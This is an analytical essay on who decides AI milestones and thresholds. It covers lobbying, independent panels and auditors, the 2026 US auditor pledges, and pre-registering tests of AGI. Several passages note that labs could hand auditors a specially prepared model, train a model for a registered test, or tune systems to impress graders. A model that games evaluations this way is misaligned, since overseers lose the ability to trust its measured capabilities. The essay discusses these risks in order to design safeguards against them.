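Companies have tried to influence thresholds before they become law, which is often cheaper than disputing them later. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to soften the AI Act while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. In a 2022 paper to officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The final Act does not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk, but it puts the most capable ones in a separate category defined by the 10²⁵ threshold.

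OpenAI was probably right about GPT-3, which had few of the abilities that worry regulators now. Officials can also discount this kind of lobbying because it is open advocacy. The conflict of interest becomes more serious if officials depend on the same companies for technical facts, such as how much compute a dangerous model needs.

European developers had a stake too. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models on which other AI products are built, after lobbying by companies including the French start-up Mistral. A company behind the leaders benefits from any threshold that covers its larger competitors' models but not its own, and it will tend to describe that threshold as the one that protects innovation.

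The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their most advanced models. The industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's that replaced the spending test with a revenue test. Revenue is easy to verify but a poor measure of danger. The spending test would have covered a start-up that raises billions of dollars and spends them on training but sells nothing, whereas the revenue test would exempt it.

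### The federal government's unpublished threshold

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. It therefore moved no threshold and created no duty. The order could still confuse people, because AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. A company that reports federal approval of its "Super Intelligence" may mean a chatbot, and anyone drafting a contract that refers to superintelligence now has to specify which meaning applies.

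A separate order in June had more practical effect. It called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the result works like a licensing system.

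The public does not know how officials decide which models the framework covers. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Federal officials do not earn a share of any lab's revenue, so they lack the developers' most obvious conflict of interest. But the government buys AI and competes with other countries over it, and its leaders have friends and opponents in the industry. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back one company's model because it was more dangerous than a competitor's or for some other reason.

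## Independent panels and auditors

Companies and governments can reduce a conflict of interest by giving part of the decision to someone without a stake. An independent panel decides whether a system has reached a milestone, while an auditor usually only checks the developer's evidence or procedures and reports on them. Either can be independent in name only. A lab could choose an expert who owns none of its shares, but pay that expert well and supply only favorable results.

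### The parts of independence

Eight questions help to establish how independent a panel or auditor really is.

| Question | How a party with a stake could take advantage |
| --- | --- |
| Who appoints the members? | Choose people whose views it already knows |
| Who pays them? | Hint at more paid work to come |
| Who can dismiss them? | Replace a member before an awkward vote |
| What can they see? | Supply selected results, or a version of the model that customers never use |
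| What question do they answer? | Ask whether a score is accurate, but not whether the test measures the milestone |
| Can they start a review themselves? | Never ask for one |
| What do they publish? | Announce a favorable verdict and bury an unfavorable one |
| Who hears appeals? | Choose the judge, or keep appealing until someone agrees |

Even an honest panel is limited by the question it is asked and by whether it can start a review itself. A panel that may only confirm a test score can't object that the test was too easy, and one that has to wait for a developer's request will never rule on a milestone the developer would rather not report.

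One way to appoint panel members comes from arbitration, where each party names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. This works well when the parties want opposite things and nobody else relies on the result. OpenAI and Microsoft only partly met those conditions in 2025, because Microsoft owned shares in OpenAI and so could also gain from a verified declaration of AGI. A panel chosen by the two companies might have been fair to both but too ready to verify AGI for regulators or other investors to rely on it.

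How much a panelist is paid matters less than what the payment depends on. A panelist who is paid in full in advance and can't work for either company for two years afterwards gains little by pleasing them.

### The AGI panel of 2025

In one sentence of its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI said that once it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. A week later, The Decoder complained in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* that the companies had given no clear definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no indication of who would sit on it.

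The announcement partly answers two of the eight questions. The panel would decide whether OpenAI's declaration was right, but neither company had published the definition the panel would use. The panel apparently couldn't start a review until OpenAI declared AGI, because it had nothing to verify before then. The companies did not explain who would appoint, pay or dismiss the members, what they would see, what they would publish or who would hear an appeal.

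The panel could therefore block a premature declaration, but it apparently couldn't force OpenAI to make an overdue one. If Microsoft had offered OpenAI something in return for waiting, for example, the panel could have done nothing. The companies could have fixed this by letting either one or the panel call for a ruling once a year.

The design had gaps even as a check on early declarations. The compute limit on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology applied only until a declaration, so it might have ended before the panel gave a verdict. The companies also announced no limit on how often OpenAI could make a declaration. If a panel wrongly accepted premature claims 20% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, three attempts would give OpenAI a 49% chance of at least one acceptance. Requiring OpenAI to wait a year after each rejection would have made repeated attempts much less attractive.

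There is no public sign that the companies ever formed the panel, though they may have privately agreed on names or a procedure. As The Decoder understood the plan, the companies would assemble the experts only after determining that they had AGI, and OpenAI never formally declared that it did. If the AGI clause ended in April 2026, as Willison concluded, a panel would have had nothing to do after that.

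If the companies did plan to wait for a declaration before choosing panel members, that was a mistake. By then, everyone would have known which system the panel had to judge, and many candidates would have publicly given their opinions of it. Each company could have chosen people whose votes it could predict, which is harder to do two or three years in advance.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

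The strongest experiment on auditors' incentives concerns factory pollution in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrialized state.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Plants in the study had to hire and pay a private firm to visit three times a year and measure their emissions. As safeguards, audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly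 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers studied 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
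- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups. The table shows the results for particles in boiler smoke. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

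| Share of readings just under the legal limit | Plant chose its auditor | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors chosen by the plants they audited reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. The plants' results clustered on the convenient side of a threshold, like the earnings of firms that reported small profits instead of small losses, but here the back-checks showed that many of the reports were false.

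Across all the pollutants they measured, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the standard. The new rules cut this to roughly 5%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The biggest reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. They reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

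The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The researchers also think the changes reinforced one another. Without back-checks, a plant could still have bribed a better-paid auditor, and even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

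#### How much applies to AI

Regulators could adapt the Gujarat rules most easily to capability thresholds. For example, an evaluator might run 50 tests of a model's hacking ability, and a second team might repeat ten of them, chosen at random. The second team would have a 92% chance of repeating at least one faked test if the evaluator had faked ten results, and a 50% chance if it had faked three. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so the second team would need several attempts at each test to distinguish a false report from ordinary variation.

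Other parts of the experiment would be harder to reproduce in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and more wanted to join the new scheme than the researchers could use. Random assignment would do less in AI because few organizations can test the most advanced models. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and had cut off utilities to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. Under a voluntary scheme, an AI lab that disliked its assigned auditor could leave.

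The most important difference is that Gujarat's auditors measured something with an agreed unit. The particle limit is 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings. No second measurement could establish whether a panel was right about AGI, so its members could not be paid for accuracy.

Even in the experiment, plants knew in advance when the auditors would visit, so they could turn on their pollution controls just for that day. A lab could similarly give its auditor a specially prepared model, so the auditor would need a way to confirm that it was the one customers used.

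Comparing an auditor's fee with the cost of running the test is useful even without a regulator. In the cases described earlier, ARC Prize's runs of Astra on one benchmark cost between $19,000 and $26,000. An auditor that charged $10,000 to verify a similar result would almost certainly be relying on the developer's figures.

### Judges who trade on the outcome

Some markets let experts with a stake in the outcome make the decision. One is the market for credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a borrower's debt. The seller pays the buyer if the borrower suffers a "credit event" such as a missed payment or a forced restructuring. Since 2009, Determinations Committees created by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) have decided whether a credit event has occurred. Like an AGI panel, they can move billions of dollars with a single decision.

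The voting members are banks and investment firms that trade these swaps and may gain or lose money depending on the answer. Each regional committee can have up to ten dealers and five investors. With all 15 seats filled, a ruling on a credit event needs 12 votes, or 80%, so the dealers can't decide it alone and any four members can block it. If no answer gets 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers. All three must agree to overturn an answer that at least 60% of the committee supported, and two are enough if support was lower. The committees publish each firm's vote.

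The committees' most controversial decision came during Greece's debt crisis. On March 1, 2012, the European committee ruled unanimously that Greece had not had a credit event, although the country was preparing to impose heavy losses on its bondholders. Critics suspected the banks on the committee of protecting themselves, but the ruling was defensible, because under the contracts a restructuring generally had to bind all holders to count. Eight days later Greece used new legal powers to force reluctant bondholders to take part, and the committee ruled unanimously that this was a credit event. Sellers of the swaps paid about $2.5 billion.

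Detailed wording helped the committee reach both decisions, but traders can also exploit it. In 2018 an investment firm that had bought swaps on the American home builder Hovnanian offered the company cheap financing if it would skip an interest payment to its own subsidiary. Hovnanian could easily afford the payment, but missing it would have triggered a payout on the swaps. A legal settlement ended the plan. In 2019 ISDA amended its definitions so that a missed payment would count only if it was connected to a decline in the borrower's financial health. A lab might similarly meet a milestone for sales or adoption by paying another company to buy its product.

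ISDA also commissioned the law firm Linklaters to review the committees. In 2024 Linklaters recommended adding independent members and creating a separate body to oversee how the committees operate.

The 80% rule is a good safeguard only if members want different outcomes. A firm that has bought swaps on a borrower wants a credit event, and a firm that has sold them doesn't. The members of an AGI panel drawn from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might all benefit if investors believed that AGI had arrived, so even a unanimous vote wouldn't be very reassuring. The panel would need several members who would lose money from a declaration, such as investors whose payments would stop.

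### The Yang–Mills committee

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, can exist as a precise mathematical theory. This is half of one of the Clay institute's prize problems. OpenAI wrote in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for its new results and organize groups to understand them.

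The Yang–Mills committee consisted of five well-known researchers. Its chair, David Gross, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the Clay institute's official description of the problem. OpenAI had approached the experts, but the committee adopted its own rules and planned to recruit more people itself. In their statements of November 3 and 25, the members did not say whether anyone was paying them.

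OpenAI's proof was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The committee concentrated on whether the definitions and the theorem in the code had their standard meanings in physics and mathematics, which the computer couldn't check. Similarly, if an engineer promised that a bridge could carry ten tons but supplied a correct calculation that it could carry eight, software could confirm the calculation without detecting that it was for the wrong weight.

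In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee reported that the theorem OpenAI first proposed as a test was "a bit too weak", because proving it would not have shown that OpenAI's model had constructed Yang–Mills theory rather than something else. The members wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's work passed them. They also found that the work did not properly credit the earlier research on which it depended.

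Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the weaker theorem to make its task easier. But a panel that could only confirm that OpenAI had passed its own test would have missed that the test was too weak. If a claimant's proposed test can be too weak in mathematics, where experts largely agree on the definitions, it can be too weak for AGI as well.

The committee had more trouble deciding what to publish. It initially withheld OpenAI's material while checking it, which caused controversy. Douglas and colleagues had promised on November 3 to announce any release a full day in advance. By November 25 they still thought a short, fixed delay was valuable, but they had concluded that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it. They released everything they still had, marked it as unassessed, and suggested that a professional society host a discussion of the rules. They had also offered to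 consider work on the problem from people outside OpenAI.

A proof is much easier to judge than AGI. The proof doesn't change while people examine it, a computer can check its logic, and anyone who distrusts the committee can run the same check. An AGI panel would depend on a developer for access to a system that might change from week to week. Its members could agree about everything the system did and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

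### Plans for AI auditors in 2026

The US government has encouraged companies to use outside auditors but has not required it. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes independent audits (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). President Trump also planned to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

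The accord originally had no deadlines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House announced on December 3 that each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the same date. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

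The companies are supposed to hire the auditors themselves, much as the plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because an auditor could start work a month before its client has to have any minimum standards in place. Those standards are internal to the company, so the client might choose the auditor, pay it and write the rules that the auditor checks.

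These audits could still be useful, because an outside team might find weaknesses that a company's own staff missed, and a company worried about accidents would want to know about them. The conflict of interest will be greatest when the auditor's findings would delay a release or embarrass the company in front of investors. The six companies could reduce this conflict without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting another body assign the auditors.

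Evaluators have also tried to define independence for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI systems, published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it has serious gaps:

- Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
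- It requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.
- It is too lenient about ties through family, friends and colleagues.
- It allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's need for future access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not receive the developer's next model, and the developer doesn't have to explain why. The same applies to the four organizations that OpenAI invited to work inside the company in November. The forum could close most of the other gaps by adding a waiting period between jobs and requiring fuller disclosure, but this problem is probably the hardest to fix. A contract that guaranteed access to the next three models, whatever the evaluator found in the first, would help.

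Bak-Coleman overstates the case by calling the evaluations "clearly captured". A weak rule shows only that a conflict of interest is possible, not that one has distorted an evaluation.

### Objections to outside judges

#### Are there enough neutral experts?

Many of the people who understand advanced AI best have worked for a lab, own shares in one or receive money from its backers. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the United Nations' supposedly independent AI panel had close links to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

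The shortage of experts without disqualifying ties is a bigger problem for auditing than for a panel. Testing every leading model takes a large permanent staff, whereas a panel might need only five people and a few substitutes. If 90% of 200 qualified experts had such ties, the remaining 20 would be enough for a panel of that size.

The experts a panel needs also depend on the question. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, and labor economists and occupational psychologists may know more than AI researchers about comparing workers. Fewer of them are likely to depend on AI labs for their income. AI researchers with conflicts of interest could still explain the technology to the panel without voting.

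#### Can auditors afford to be strict?

An auditor that needs repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The difference between the ratings was larger when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

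Paying auditors from a common fund and having someone other than the client assign them breaks the link between a favorable report and the next contract. Limiting how long an auditor can work for one client is not enough. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but an auditor with a reputation for leniency could move on to another plant. Having investors pay would not always help in AI either, because a lab's investors may want a finding that AGI has arrived as much as the lab does.

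#### Does secrecy make outside review impossible?

Labs have good reasons to protect model weights, details of security flaws and unreleased products. Panel members may have to examine these on the developer's premises and promise not to disclose them. But the public doesn't need this material to know who sat on the panel, what definition they used, how they voted and broadly why.

The contract should let panel members publish their verdict on a fixed date without the developer's permission. The developer could have 30 days beforehand to ask for technical details to be removed, but someone else would decide which requests were reasonable. Without this right to publish, a panel could end up like Epoch AI, which for a time was not free to reveal that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

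#### Can a panel rescue a vague definition?

When a definition is vague, the choice of panelists can decide the result even if all of them are honest. Suppose 40% of qualified experts think a particular system is AGI. A panel of five chosen at random from them would have a 32% chance of a majority in favor. If the appointing party instead drew from a pool in which 60% held that view, the chance would be 68%. A larger panel would make the problem worse. With 25 members, the chances would be 15% and 85%.

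In either case the company could truthfully announce that a majority of independent experts had verified AGI. Most people would take the announcement more seriously than the company's own opinion, although the verdict might depend mainly on who chose the experts.

The members could try to fix a vague definition themselves, as the Yang–Mills committee did when it wrote stronger tests. But that committee could rely on an established understanding of what Yang–Mills theory is. An AGI panel that wrote its own test would be choosing the definition, probably after its members had seen how the system performed. A panel should therefore be able to decline to rule if the contract doesn't define AGI clearly enough. The contract would have to specify what happens to the payments in that case, or the parties would end up in court over the same undefined term.

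## Fixing the test in advance

Pre-registration means recording the test, the pass mark and the analysis in a dated, unalterable form before anyone knows the results, so that a panel doesn't have to settle a vague definition afterwards. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers who pre-register a study publicly post its design and analysis plan before they see any outcomes, and report every analysis they planned. This last requirement stops a lab from registering ten tests and announcing only the one it passed.

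Pre-registration is easy to confuse with three other practices:

- Publishing criteria is only part of it. Tesla published the milestones for Elon Musk's pay in detail but left its directors to interpret them. A registration also fixes how somebody will apply the criteria, and nobody can quietly edit it.
- A secret holdout set hides questions from developers. A registration fixes the rules, which can be public while the questions stay hidden. FrontierMath's holdout limited what OpenAI could see but did not fix the harness in which OpenAI reported its score.
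- A forecast predicts whether a system will pass. A registration states what would count as passing, and its author may have no idea what will happen.

Researchers usually lock a plan by posting it on a public registry. They can also publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash lets them prove later which version they wrote without revealing it in the meantime. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) locked its criteria this way with a hash function called MD5. A contract worth billions would need a stronger function, because people can now construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. A dishonest party could prepare an easy test and a hard one with the same hash, publish the hash, and later reveal whichever test suited it.

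Of the four powers, pre-registration mainly limits the power to choose the definition and the test, by restricting late choices. It also leaves less room for judgment in declaring the result, since that only requires comparing a score with a pass mark. It makes unfavorable evidence harder to leave out, but it doesn't show that the evidence is genuine.

Fixing the test in advance does not stop a party from choosing a self-serving test. A lab whose model excels at office work can register a test of office work without breaking any rule. Registering early reduces this problem, because it is hard to predict which test will suit a model that won't exist for three years.

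### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have registered trials for decades. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered in advance, and only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit.

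Registration required the researchers to name their main outcome beforehand. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so under the old rules researchers might have presented those 12 as successes.

The study was observational, and other things changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more closely involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some other explanations. Trials used a placebo about as often before 2000 as after (60% and 64%), and industry support, which was very common in the later trials, would normally push results toward showing a benefit. They still concluded that they could not show registration caused the drop.

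A larger comparison, in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, found a smaller difference, with favorable results in 89% of 35 unregistered trials and 64% of 390 registered ones. But registration can prevent outcome switching only if it comes before researchers measure the outcome. When the comparison accounted for this timing, the gap narrowed to 76% against 64%, which was not significant by the study's standard.

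Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. In 58 of them, the reported outcomes differed from the planned ones in ways that broke reporting guidelines the journals had endorsed. The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. *COMPare* counted openly declared changes as correct, so it measured only undeclared changes.

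They sent the journals 58 letters of correction, and 23 were published. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. A milestone contract should therefore name someone to compare the result with the registration and give that person the same right to publish that a panel has.

In psychology, the largest difference comes from registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 standard papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers. Registered reports limit researchers' freedom to adjust their analysis, but they also remove journals' preference for positive results, so the comparison can't show how much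 each contributes to the gap. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier ideas, since they know the journal will publish a negative result.

The evidence for only filing a plan is weaker. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes a comparison between studies whose authors had only filed a plan with a registry and similar unregistered studies. About 68% of the results were positive in each group.

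Wiseman and Watt studied a stricter registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. Its administrators ask for revisions to almost every plan before posting it permanently. Researchers found support for 16% of 100 registered hypotheses and 46.6% of 204 unregistered ones. Parapsychology is a useful test case because, if psychic abilities don't exist, nearly all its positive results are false. However, Watt helped found the registry, and the two authors classified the studies themselves, so an independent replication would be useful.

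These comparisons suggest that a registration works best when someone has reviewed it for gaps and the authors can't withdraw it.

### Pre-registered tests of AI

AI researchers may need registration more than psychologists do, because they can rerun a test for a few cents. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a later estimate. Language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on the model, the wording and other defensible choices. Vaccaro recommends registering the exact model version, the full prompt, the computing budget, the grader, and the rules for retries and invalid answers. Researchers should also disclose how many versions they tried before registering.

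The service that runs a model can also affect its score. In *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), researchers at the software company Iterate.ai tested the same version of one model through two set-ups and got scores of 77.38 and 82.54. Leaving failed responses out of the calculation also changed the systems' ranking. A contract with a pass mark of 80 would have needed to specify which set-up to use and how to count failed responses.

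If a test uses an existing model, a researcher can secretly run the test before registering it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah therefore propose registering a test for the next eligible model to be released (*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, 2026). They tried 11 set-ups on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 scientific reviews from 2020 AI had written. The correct answer was presumably none, because public chatbots did not yet exist.

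The researchers registered their plan on March 25, 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Seven set-ups had produced a false finding on the previous model, but six of them did not on Grok 4.20. Waiting for the next model would have taken about two weeks on average.

Luck could explain much of this result. The other question was which of two days in a person's food diary had fewer calories, and the later day was correct about half the time. Thomas and colleagues counted a finding as false if the model chose the later day at least 53 times in 100. A model that guessed at random would do that about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false findings should disappear with the next model by chance. The researchers observed 73% across 44 cases. The method is still useful, because a milestone contract should screen out lucky results. It is less effective against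 a developer, because the developer builds the next model and can train it for the registered test.

Researchers who register a test don't always follow the plan. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) was supposed to keep all results hidden until sixty training runs were complete, but the software evaluated each run as it finished, so the researchers had seen results before they corrected an error in one of the study's files. They disclosed this, and readers can judge whether seeing the results influenced the correction. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one part of the experiment kept failing. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers recorded that another failure would count as missing data, and they followed that rule when it failed again.

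Researchers have also begun to register tests of dangerous capabilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers used independent adjudicators and registered their analysis before they learned which participants had received AI help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered those criteria in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party is sensible for tests whose details could help an attacker.

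### How written criteria lead to disputes

Forecasting sites have long had to write criteria for AI milestones that strangers can apply years later. In 2020 the site Metaculus opened a question on when someone would announce a "weakly general" AI system. A single system had to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots that pass as human
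- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns
- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten past exams
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

This question is far more specific than OpenAI's charter, but its conditions became outdated. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, and developers began training models on much of the public web, which contains many more than ten SAT exams. A system could greatly exceed the abilities the question was meant to test and still fail a strict reading of it. A forecaster therefore has to predict how strictly the site will interpret the question, as well as how fast AI will improve.

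A small bet shows how such a dispute can develop. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 an AI image generator would be able to follow complicated descriptions. They fixed five prompts in advance, such as an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick. The AI would produce ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least one picture was completely right for three of the five prompts.

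Three months later Alexander announced victory, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Because Imagen was not available for pictures of people, the prompts asked for robots instead. Readers objected that some pictures had incorrect details. Surge AI, a company that sells human judgments of AI output, then had its workers assess the pictures, and the workers disagreed with Alexander. He withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. In 2025 he announced that a newer model from OpenAI had met the terms.

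Alexander declared the result of a bet that could win him $100 and, more importantly, a reputation for good forecasting. Surge gained some publicity but had no obvious stake in either answer. The written terms didn't cover a model that couldn't accept the prompts, and judges could disagree about what counted as "completely right". Testing early also gave Alexander extra chances to win, because he could wait for a better model if the first one failed. With billions of dollars at stake, a party that made a premature claim would have much less reason to withdraw it.

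### A registration for AGI

The charter's phrase "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" leaves all of these matters open. The table shows one way to settle them. The numbers of tasks, people and attempts are invented, but the list of jobs comes from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that divides the economy into 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks.

| Item | Registered rule |
| --- | --- |
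| Occupations | All 1,016, including physical work |
| Weights | Each occupation's total US pay in 2025, divided equally among its tasks |
| Task sampling | A public random draw of 1,000 tasks, after the developer submits its system, with better-paid work more likely to come up |
| Assignments | Working professionals turn each task into a concrete assignment and keep it secret |
| Human baseline | Five people with at least three years' experience in the job, using their normal software but no generative AI |
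| Harness | The version that customers can buy, with internet access, standard software and any robot on sale, and no human help |
| Cost limit | No more per task than the average pay of the five people |
| Attempts | One per task, with crashes and refusals counted as losses, and one full run a year for at most four years |
| Winning a task | Graders, who are not told who did the work, prefer the system's version to those of at least three of the five people |
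| Ties | A tie with a person counts against the system, because the charter says "outperform" |
| Pass mark | The system wins at least 540 of the 1,000 tasks |
| Who runs it | An evaluator that neither company chose, which publishes every result |

The pass mark is above 500 to allow for luck. A system that was better at exactly half of the tasks would win 531 or more about 2.5% of the time. Over four yearly runs, it would have an almost 10% chance of doing so at least once. Requiring 540 wins brings the four-run chance back to about 2.5%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI research systems, in which every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it. Otherwise, a lab could abandon any run that was going badly without using up any of the allowance.

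The test would be expensive but affordable. If each assignment took six hours at $50 an hour, the 5,000 pieces of human work would cost $1.5 million, far less than the $24 billion at stake in the earlier example of a lab that declares AGI.

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) show that a test covering all 1,016 occupations can be much cheaper than OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44. They estimate that producing their questions costs less than $1,000, partly because AI writes many of them. AI also grades the answers. Using simulated workers, they estimate that current models could save people substantial time on at least half of their tasks in 46.6% of occupations. Saving a worker time is much easier than outperforming the worker, so this figure doesn't mean that AI can outperform people at close to "most" work.

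Several of the registered rules are debatable. The human baseline could be artificially weak, because few professionals may still work without generative AI by the time of the test. A developer could object that the rule on ties is harsh when a task has only one right answer, since a perfect system could only tie with a competent person. Registration requires both parties to argue about these choices before they know who benefits, but it doesn't make the choices correct.

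#### How the weights can decide the verdict

The choice of weights has the largest effect. Suppose the system does well at desk work and badly at everything else, and all work falls into the following three groups (the figures are invented).

| Type of work | Share of total pay | Share of hours worked | Tasks the system wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desk work | 55% | 40% | 80% |
| Care and services in person | 20% | 30% | 35% |
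| Manual work | 25% | 30% | 20% |

Weighted by pay, the system wins 56% of the work:

0.55 × 80 + 0.20 × 35 + 0.25 × 20 = 56.

Weighted by hours, it wins 48.5%:

0.40 × 80 + 0.30 × 35 + 0.30 × 20 = 48.5.

The same system passes under the first weighting and fails under the second. Both weightings are reasonable. Weighting by pay is closer to the usual meaning of "economically valuable", but it counts an hour of a lawyer's time as worth many hours of a care worker's. Weighting by hours better reflects how much of people's working time the system could take over.

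A lab that profits from AGI and knows its models are best at desk work would propose weighting work by pay, while an investor whose rights end at AGI would propose weighting it by hours. Pre-registration would hold them to whichever they chose, but the choice would still depend on their bargaining power. They could register both weightings and require the system to pass under each. That would make a premature declaration less likely and a late one more likely, so the lab would probably want something in return.

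### When a fixed test goes out of date

The main objection to fixing a test in advance is that it can go out of date before the contract ends, especially once developers have a financial reason to train for it. ARC-AGI-3 went out of date within eight months.

A broad test provides some protection against training to the test, because a developer that trained its system for every kind of task in the O*NET database might end up with something close to what the milestone describes. But the developer could also train the system to produce work that looks impressive to graders, as some developers may have done with voters on Chatbot Arena.

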